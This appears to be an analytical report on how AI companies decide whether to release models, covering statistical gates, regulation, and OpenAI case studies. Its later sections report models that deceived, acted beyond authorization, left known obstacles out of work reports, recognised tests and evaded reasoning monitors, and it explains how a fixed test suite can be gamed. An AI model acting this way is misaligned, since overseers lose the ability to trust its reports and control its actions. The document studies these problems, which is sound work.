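Kaur calculated that eight public safety tests are too small to reliably detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The smallest, with 250 prompts, would detect it 15% of the time, and the largest, with 2,100, 59% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

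A gate that blocks only statistically significant regressions also becomes easier to pass as the test gets noisier. A company that cut its test from 500 prompts to 100 would save money and catch fewer regressions, so its candidates would pass more often.

### Putting the burden of proof on the candidate

Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so a company tries to show that its new drug isn't much worse than the existing one. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the company fixes a margin in advance and calculates a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is. The drug passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

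An AI company can do the same with failure rates. Let p be the incumbent's measured failure rate and q the candidate's, each from a separate sample of n prompts, and let M be the margin. The candidate passes only if

(q − p) + 1.645 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n] < M

The left side is the upper confidence bound on the increase. The multiplier of 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% test. The FDA's interval is stricter, with a multiplier of 1.96 and a one-sided error of 2.5%.

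Suppose the margin is 1 point and each model fails on 10 of its 500 prompts. The measured increase is zero, but the upper bound is about 1.5 points, so the candidate fails. It would pass with 8 or fewer failures. With so few prompts, this result can't rule out an increase of more than a point, though a company that measured no increase may find the decision harsh.

The table gives the approximate chance that a candidate passes each kind of gate when the incumbent's true failure rate is 2% and the margin is 1 point.

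| Prompts per model | No significant increase: candidate at 2% | No significant increase: candidate at 3% | Non-inferiority: candidate at 2% | Non-inferiority: candidate at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 20% | 87% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 95% | under 1% | over 99% | 5% |

A small sample lets bad candidates through under the ordinary significance test, but blocks good ones under the non-inferiority test. The non-inferiority test therefore gives a company that wants to release its models a reason to run larger tests, which is probably the best argument for using it. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 32 measures, a non-inferiority gate released the harmful candidate 2.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a gate that tested for significant harm.

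The non-inferiority gate doesn't need a Bonferroni correction either. A candidate has to pass every test, so one that is unacceptably bad on any measure has at most a 5% chance of release, however many other tests there are. But each added test still makes a good candidate less likely to be released. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, it passes all of them only 1.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance overall, it needs a 99.4% chance of passing each test. In the example with a 2% failure rate, that takes nearly 7,000 prompts per model on every test, compared with about 2,400 for a single test.

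Running both models on the same prompts can make the comparison more precise. Suppose each fails on 10 of the same 500 prompts, and 8 of those failures are shared. The models then differ on only 4 prompts, and the upper bound on the difference in their failure rates falls from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.7, which is low enough to pass. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the models are, and with so few disagreements an exact test would be safer than this approximation.

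Some AI researchers already use the test. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses it to check whether a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) will be about as accurate on a user's data as it was in testing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares methods using a margin of 2 accuracy points, registered in advance. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the test to clustered data, such as families of similar prompts.

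There is less evidence that it would work for releases of large models. Zhang and colleagues relied mostly on simulated data, and their one trial on real data used small networks that read handwritten digits. The trial had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a margin of 3 points. Every proposed update failed, even after further training had raised average accuracy, so the incumbent stayed in place.

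### The margin and the quality of the test

A candidate can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the incumbent. If the measured failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, with 10,000 prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The candidate is almost certainly worse, but it still passes a gate with a 1-point margin. The FDA includes this kind of result among its examples of successful trials.

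Companies may therefore be tempted to choose a wide margin. With only 500 prompts, a company could set the margin at 3 points and pass most candidates that are as good as the incumbent. The EMA, the European drug regulator, rejects this practice in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a meaningful loss, the company should admit that it can't show non-inferiority, rather than pick a margin it can meet.

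The EMA draft also doesn't allow companies to justify a wider margin by citing a drug's expected advantages elsewhere, such as fewer side effects. But when regulators later weigh all the evidence, a proven advantage of this kind can make a modest loss acceptable. The final decision on the drug is therefore partly compensatory, even though the margin is not.

Poor tests also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, but an automatic grader misses half of all failures. The company will measure a rise from 1% to 2%, half the true increase. If the jailbreaks in the test are so old that they work on neither model, it will measure no difference. Such insensitivity makes success less likely in a trial meant to prove that a drug is better, but the EMA warns that it makes false success more likely in a non-inferiority trial. In an example from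 *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10% if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment.

Drug trials can guard against this by including a placebo group, where that is ethical, to show whether the trial could have detected a difference. An AI company could include a model it knows is unsafe, such as one without refusal training. If the test can't distinguish that model from the incumbent, a pass by the candidate means very little.

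### Testing until something passes

A company usually saves many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Suppose a bad checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing the gate by luck. If the company tests ten bad checkpoints independently and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen even if nobody cheats or trains on the test. Software engineers face a similar problem when they rerun an unreliable test until it passes.

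Checkpoints from the same training run tend to succeed and fail together, so the real figure may well be lower. Still, a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and outsiders can't tell which one they are seeing unless the company reports how many attempts it made.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 independent candidates, all slightly worse than the rule allowed. A gate that accepted any candidate passing at the 5% level released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A company can instead search freely on development data, choose one candidate, and test it once on data not used to choose it. It can also test candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. With the ten bad checkpoints, this would keep the chance of a bad release at 10%, because no later checkpoint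 could be tested unless the first one passed.

A company that fixes a model after a failure has good reason to test it again. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose requires the company to use new test data or to have planned for repeated testing in advance.

### Drift from release to release

The small losses that a relative gate allows can add up, as they did under the tolerance rule. With a margin of 1 point, a safety score of 95 could fall to 87 over eight releases without any candidate exceeding the margin. A non-inferiority test slows the decline, since a candidate that is a full point worse passes only 5% of the time, but it doesn't stop smaller losses. With 10,000 prompts, a candidate whose failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5% passes about three times in four.

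Clinical researchers call this biocreep. Drug B is slightly worse than drug A but passes, then drug C is slightly worse than B and also passes. Eventually a company may win approval for a drug that does nothing. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about stents and heart valves that companies compare only with the previous generation.

It is less clear how often biocreep happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of eleven trials in which each new drug after the first had to keep at least half the benefit of an existing one. When each drug worked equally well from trial to trial, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of the series, and in most settings far fewer. This was partly because some new drugs were better than the old ones, and probably also because a new drug became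 the standard for later trials only if its estimated effect was larger than the current standard's.

The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45% over the series. Ineffective drugs then won approval in up to 16.3% of the series and harmful ones in up to 4.9%. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about how well the existing drug worked, these figures reached 48% and 36%. AI companies could have a similar problem if they rely on an incumbent's old test results while attackers find new ways around its safeguards.

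Evidence from real trials is mixed. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected results from 63 completed trials, found that the new treatments were slightly better than the old ones on average, and concluded that biocreep was not imminent, at least on average. But *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins in 174 trials and found that many offered little protection. Assuming that 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, the median chance that a treatment was worse after passing was 56%, but this figure depends heavily on that assumption.

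A company can prevent this drift by keeping one point of comparison fixed. Apart from testing errors, an absolute gate with a minimum of 94 blocks any model whose true score is lower, however gradual the decline. Comparing every candidate with the original model, which scored 95, and allowing a margin of 1 point has the same effect. *A victim of its own progress* recommends a similar approach for migraine drugs, with margins based on the original placebo trials.

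But a fixed reference doesn't protect later improvements. If the company's models improve from 95 to 99, a later candidate can fall to 94 and still pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, found both problems in simulations of updates to diagnostic software. When each update was a little worse on one measure and slightly better on another, comparing it only with the latest approved version led to a clear decline on both. When the updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered, comparing them only with the original version gave the worst results, hardly different from approving everything.

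Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. In the example, once a model had scored 99, a later candidate would have to score at least 98. They also describe a less strict policy that tolerates occasional drops and permits more approvals as the software proves better than earlier versions. Both policies assume that the patients and data stay broadly the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case in which they change. To make the comparison for AI models, the company also has to keep its old models and run them on new tests, since their old scores may no longer mean much.

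### Error bars in published safety results

To judge whether a gate's decision was sound, outsiders need at least the number of trials and the number of failures. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one rate of harmful behavior reported with both exact numbers. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for similar prompts. The review was preliminary and included a document as old as Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, so it is limited evidence about the newest system cards. But it suggests that companies have often published safety results without the information needed to calculate their uncertainty.

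Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported on the Claude 2 card that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. That number matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

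The missing counts matter less for some claims than for others. In OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target, the rate fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, which would be convincing evidence of improvement even with 50 runs per model. But zero violations in 100 independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate as high as 0.3%. At either rate, an agent that carries out millions of tasks could commit thousands of violations.

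Kaur recommends that companies publish the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, an upper confidence bound and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. They should choose that smallest effect and the decision rule before they see the results. Companies already have most of this information when they run a test, so reporting it would take little extra work.

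## What AI companies' release rules say and how they were applied

The large AI companies' published release rules contain very few numbers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the company's leaders must judge whether the safeguards on a High-level model are good enough for release. The framework covers three dangerous capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.

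OpenAI has applied this rule to several recent models. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and released them with safeguards adapted to each one. GPT-6 Astra then became the company's first model at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released to customers that is High in AI self-improvement. In each case, OpenAI added protections when a model crossed a threshold, and still released it. That may be how the rule should work, but only if the protections are good enough, which the threshold does not measure.

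### Who decides, and what they may consider

Other companies' frameworks work in a similar way. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | What holds back a release | Who decides | How rivals or benefits can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
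| Anthropic, February 2026 | Failure to meet the safeguards that Anthropic has committed to on its own | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stricter safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) | A corporate governance body | Adoption may depend on whether other developers take similar measures |
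| Meta, February 2025 | High risk that safeguards have not reduced to moderate | Senior leadership | Meta considers benefits, and its top risk level covers only disasters that the model would uniquely make possible |

xAI chose a more exact rule. Under its August 2025 framework, it releases a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to state things they don't believe. These are absolute gates, and an outsider with the test could check them. The limit on lying also shows that an exact rule can be a lax one, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

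All five companies make their own release decisions. The people who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient work for the company that paid to develop the model, so the rule protects against commercial pressure only as far as those people can resist it.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's clause about rivals lets the company relax a requirement only after it confirms that the risks in the world have changed, announces the adjustment, and judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also has to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

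There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose 1,000 people would use an unprotected model to carry out attacks, and a rival's unprotected model already reaches 900 of them. If a second company releases an unprotected model that offers about the same help, it adds at most 100 attackers. Withholding that model prevents at most a tenth of the harm it would have prevented before the rival's release, but the company still gives up all the benefits of releasing it.

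But every other developer can make the same calculation. Once one company drops its safeguards, each of the others can point out that its own contribution to the risk is small. The rival might also repair its model a month later, and the 900 attackers would lose access unless a second company had relaxed its safeguards in the meantime. Two companies could each cite the other as the reason not to tighten their safeguards.

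The clause turns an absolute gate into a relative one, with a rival's model as the point of comparison instead of the incumbent. The drift that small margins allow between releases could then also happen between companies. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, especially the requirement to announce the change publicly, which can discourage a company from making even an adjustment that is easy to justify.

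A minimum that applied to everyone would remove most of the need for such clauses. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* that companies' own frameworks should develop into widely mandated requirements for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

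METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what the Code asks for. METR wrote it from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code and, in a later version, on California's law. Its central rule is a gate that lets the company continue developing, selling or using a model only if the company judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

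In METR's example, the company begins testing a model before release. It runs lighter tests whenever the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. It runs a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and normally repeats it at least every six months for its most capable models on sale.

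However, the company sets the limits itself. METR gives example risk tiers but notes that the Code doesn't prescribe them and developers can choose others. One example tier covers a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. Another company could set the tier at four hours or forty. METR also says it doesn't believe its own example reduces risks to an acceptable level.

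The example also has a relative gate. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", the company doesn't have to give independent evaluators the same access and can skip some of the six-monthly reassessments. This saves effort on minor updates, but it relies on the original assessment having been right. The requirement for strong security against theft also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. The argument for this exemption is similar to the one for OpenAI's clause about rivals, but stronger, because few people would bother to steal a model weaker than one they can get for free.

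SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The law does not set a safety minimum. In the passage METR quotes, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" matters such as national and international standards. A developer that breaks its own published rule can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

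Holding a company to its promises makes them more credible, but it may also discourage precise ones. If a company breaks a promise to block any model with a failure rate above 2%, anyone can prove it, but a company that promises sufficient safeguards can nearly always argue that it kept its word.

The two sets of rules also differ on how companies must disclose changes to their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies that signed the EU Code must send updates to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five business days. The public may see only a summary, and only where necessary. The AI Office would therefore probably learn of a weakened rule before Californians did, but Californians would be more likely to get an explanation than the European public.

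The Code covers more of a model's behavior than SB 53 does. SB 53 covers catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. METR's example, which follows the Code, includes a category for loss of control, with deception and misalignment among its possible causes. The Code also requires companies to report on how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that researchers had requested this as good practice and that the Code makes it a filing to the AI Office.

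This difference in coverage matters because OpenAI's best-known release decisions of 2025 and 2026 were mainly about flattery, disobedience and misleading reports, rather than weapons or cyberattacks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

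OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake on May 2. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

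The decision was compensatory, since users' approval outweighed testers' unease. But a strict gate might not have helped either, because OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The only warning came from testers who couldn't quantify their concern. The Preparedness Framework didn't cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had just removed persuasion, perhaps the nearest category, from the framework's core risks (Fortune, 2025).

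OpenAI responded by promising to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, including problems with hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI's promise to let testers' unease block a launch is close to a non-compensatory rule, and an unusually broad one, because a concern without a score can stop a model with excellent scores. The promise is also hard to check because it doesn't specify how serious the unease has to be or how many testers have to share it. OpenAI said in the same account that it would approve each model's behavior by weighing quantitative and qualitative signals, which sounds more like case-by-case judgment. A "blocking concern" could mean a problem that must stop a launch or one that can.

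### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of the company blocking a model over its behavior. It confirmed the decision on September 28, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without asking for further directions.

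Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this ability against unauthorized behavior. The added persistence probably made the unauthorized behavior worse. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but it will also have more occasions to try a route that nobody has approved. If the same tendency produces both results, the company can't easily train away the unauthorized behavior while keeping the improvement in completing tasks.

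The incumbent, GPT-6 Astra, had never gone beyond its authorized target in OpenAI's main test of that behavior, so under a relative gate without a margin, a single violation on the same test would have counted against the candidate. On September 9, six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added a note to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

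Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, while Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all. OpenAI has not released it since, and the next Astra model was GPT-6.2. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, so it blocked one model and not the whole series.

The decision fits the May 2025 promise well. Deception was on the list of blocking concerns, the model was deceptive, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said it was peculiar even to debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

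Carmakers do sell cars with a very small chance of brake failure, so even in the comparison with brakes, the argument is about how small that chance has to be. Baronchelli acknowledged that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also welcomed the decision, but noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorization. He wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to find out how the company had made this one.

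SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, so a cancelled model may never have one. The public therefore tends to know most about the models that passed, although information about the ones that failed would be more useful for working out where the limit lies.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

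*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's summary of the two models' safety results, which were mixed. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might hand over a finished analysis without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI also found regressions in jailbreak resistance. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

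OpenAI added mitigations for two of these problems. It adjusted both models' refusal boundaries so that they would refuse more high-risk requests. It also added instructions to Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these instructions substantially reduce the omissions.

Neither measure solves the whole problem. Mowshowitz considers the loss of jailbreak resistance only partly mitigated, and the instructions in Codex don't automatically apply to products that other businesses build on the model. A model with stricter refusals will probably also refuse some harmless requests.

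Mowshowitz also doubts that similar alignment scores mean similar alignment. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenges facing the models to grow, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. His argument has some merit. If models behave better when they recognize a test, and the new model recognizes tests more often, its score could stay the same while its behavior in ordinary use got worse. But the score could also stay the same because the behavior hadn't changed, and the test alone can't show which happened.

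A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so a company that changes the model afterwards needs to run at least the most important tests again. Some people with early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops or gave up on tasks too soon. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the final three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. An outside safety evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), had led OpenAI to repair a weakness in the model's refusals, but SecureBio delivered its final report four days before release, so it may not have covered the last changes.

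### Which rule fits the three decisions

Both Astra candidates did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting truthfully on their own work. OpenAI cancelled one and released the other. The table compares four rules OpenAI might have been following.

| Rule | GPT-4o update, released | GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra, released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regression allowed on a safety measure | Fits, because no test covered sycophancy | Fits | Does not fit |
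| Gate with an unpublished limit or margin | Fits, for the same reason | Fits if the model was beyond the limit | Fits if the model was within it |
| Gate with waivers | Fits | Fits | Fits if OpenAI made an exception |
| Case-by-case weighing | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The record excludes only the first rule. A company that allowed no regressions would have had to hold back GPT-6.2 Astra until it had removed that model's regressions. It would also have had to hold back GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't treat every drop as a failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on an image test involving hateful content, and OpenAI noted that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Treating such a drop as noise is sensible if the test is large enough.

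Jain's remark about the bar suggests that OpenAI has a gate with an unpublished limit. Such a gate could explain any release decision, depending on the limit. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was far below the limit, while GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly worse than the incumbent but still above it. GPT-6.1 Astra also had a problem with staying within its authorized scope, and OpenAI reported no equivalent problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. Both decisions would also make sense if OpenAI has a strict limit for staying within scope and a looser one, or none, for reporting obstacles.

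A related possibility is that OpenAI applies its limits to the model and its safeguards together. Moving a boundary could reduce the refusal problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, and adding instructions could reduce the omissions. Persistence that turns into unauthorized action may have no such quick fix. The rule would then be to fix a failure if possible and otherwise block the model, which is how the Preparedness Framework treats dangerous capabilities. This rule would still be a gate if OpenAI tested the repaired version and would have withheld it after another failure.

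The evidence for waivers is weaker, because OpenAI hasn't described the release of GPT-6.2 Astra as an exception to a failed gate. It reported the regressions alongside its mitigations. If the company has no written limit for these measures, it didn't waive one.

Case-by-case weighing fits all three decisions, but it would fit almost any others too, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's explanations are better evidence. It said it launched the GPT-4o update because users' reactions outweighed testers' doubts, and it then promised to weigh different kinds of signals before each launch. In the Associated Press's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorized behavior. These explanations suggest case-by-case weighing because a company with a strict gate wouldn't need to balance anything once a model had failed.

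The GPT-4o decision also came before the promise to block launches over behavior, so there is no reason to expect one rule to explain all three decisions. OpenAI has since shown that it will give up a major release over a model's behavior, which it did not do in April 2025. The two later decisions look most like the result of weighing safety against other factors, with safety counting heavily enough to stop a launch, but a true gate with unpublished limits would look the same from outside.

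OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the same tests side by side. It already has the tests, which appear in the "Blocker Deception" sections of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and of the card for its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update, which came out nine days after the company confirmed the cancellation. If GPT-6.1 Astra concealed obstacles no more often than GPT-6.2 Astra does, a fixed limit on that behavior can't have been the reason for cancelling it, but if it did so five times as often, an ordinary gate becomes a much better explanation.

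Scores alone wouldn't show who made the decision, whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway, or how much the circumstances mattered. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. By November, OpenAI had gone more than two months without a new top model. Either fact could have influenced the decision if the company was weighing the case individually rather than applying a gate, which should exclude such considerations.

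OpenAI's commitments about monitoring are similarly uncertain. Three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that the company would withhold further scaling "as needed", but did not say how much loss of monitorability would be too much.

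## Overfitting to a fixed regression suite

Side-by-side scores for two models are useful only if the tests still measure what the company built them to measure. That becomes less certain each time the company reruns the same regression suite. Developers may train a model on the suite's failures, so that it learns those particular prompts. Even if they never train on the suite, repeatedly choosing among candidates by their scores may leave them with a model that performs better on the suite than it does for users. Both are forms of overfitting, which means doing well on the data used to build or choose a model and worse on new data of the same kind.

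### Training on the failures

Suppose a suite contains 200 prompts that ask for dangerous help in disguised ways, and the incumbent gives a harmful answer to 5% of all prompts of this kind. It fails on 10 of the 200. The developers write good answers to those 10 prompts, add them to the training data and train the model further. When they rerun the suite, the new candidate has no failures.

The ten prompts were only a sample of the ways to get a harmful answer from the model. One might have hidden the request in a spreadsheet formula, and another in an invented court transcript. If the model learns in training to refuse those ten prompts and close variants, this may remove only 8% of failures, lowering the true rate from 5% to 4.6%. Over ten million such prompts, the model would give 460,000 harmful answers instead of 500,000.

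By the rule of three, no failures in 200 trials would normally put the true failure rate below about 1.5%. A model with a true failure rate of 4.6% would get a perfect score on 200 fresh prompts only about once in 12,000 attempts. But both calculations assume that nobody used the prompts to change the model. Once the developers have trained on the failures, the perfect score shows little more than that the model learned the answers to those prompts.

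A fresh set of 200 prompts would produce about nine failures. That is too close to ten to show whether the repair helped, but it does show that the true rate is well above zero. If the repair had been general and cut the rate to 0.5%, the fresh set would produce about one failure.

Training on failures can still be worthwhile. Users may often send those ten prompts or close copies of them, and rerunning the prompts later will show whether an old problem has come back. Some repairs also generalize much better than this one, but the company can't tell from the repaired prompts whether a given repair generalizes.

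### Choosing by score

A company that tests many checkpoints will sometimes pass a bad one by luck. The problem gets worse when each choice depends on earlier results, which statisticians call adaptive selection.

A developer who knows none of the answers to a test with n yes-or-no questions can still expect to beat 50% by submitting k randomly filled answer sheets, seeing the score of each, and picking the best. Each sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The best sheet's score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(log k / n). With 200 questions and 50 sheets, the best one will score about 58%.

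The developer can do better by combining the sheets. First, the developer reverses every answer on any sheet that scored below 50%. Each sheet is now slightly better than chance on this test, with an average score of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n. Then, for each question, the developer takes the majority answer among the k sheets. The expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n, and the chance variation in that number is about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of 0.8 × √(k/n) standard deviations. As long as this is small, the combined sheet scores about

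1/2 + 0.32 × √(k/n)

With 200 questions and 50 submissions, the combined sheet would score 66% on the fixed suite. It would still score 50% on new questions, because the developer learned nothing about the subject. Four times as many submissions would double the inflation, until the approximation breaks down.

AI companies don't fill in their safety tests at random, but a developer who tries 50 changes to the training data, keeps each one that raises the score and combines them is doing something similar. Some of those changes made the model safer and others just happened to score well on these 200 prompts, and the developer can't tell from the scores which did which. Most developers aren't trying to exploit the test, so the square-root formula is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

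### Limiting what the scores reveal

Participants in machine learning competitions can overfit in the same way, because they submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k, where k is the number of submissions, and propose an algorithm, the Ladder, that reveals less about the scores.

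The organizer records the best score so far and sets a step size. If a new submission beats the record by more than the step, the organizer publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the organizer republishes the old record. For example, with a step of 2 points and a record of 80, the organizer publishes 80 for a submission that scores 81.5 and 82 for one that scores 82.7.

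The attack with random answer sheets fails against the Ladder because hardly any sheet beats the record by a full step, so the developer can't tell which sheets to reverse. However many submissions there are, a record that moves in steps of 2 points can improve only about 50 times between 0 and 100. The participant therefore learns very little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the error in the published record is at most proportional to

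(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten but only doubles log k. No method can get the error below an amount proportional to √(log k / n), even if the participant fixes every submission in advance.

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error under the Ladder's bound takes eight times as many test items, compared with four times for a single model on a fresh test. The bound also assumes one record per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An AI company with ten teams submitting candidates separately would have a similar problem unless the teams shared one record.

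The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, lets developers ask more kinds of questions. The developers have their own data, and an algorithm guards a second set. When they ask for a model's failure rate, the algorithm calculates it on both sets. If the two rates roughly agree, it returns the rate from the developers' own data, which reveals almost nothing about the guarded set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the guarded set's rate with random noise added, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers. In the example with 200 repaired prompts, the rate would be 0% on the developers' data and about 4.6% on the guarded set, so the algorithm would expose the narrow repair. When these answers run out, the company needs new data.

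Both methods work only if the developers never see the guarded items. Safety teams usually want to see them, because they can't tell from a score of 4.6% what went wrong. The added noise also makes changes in rare harms hard to detect. Half a percentage point hardly matters when the failure rate is 5%, but it would hide a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

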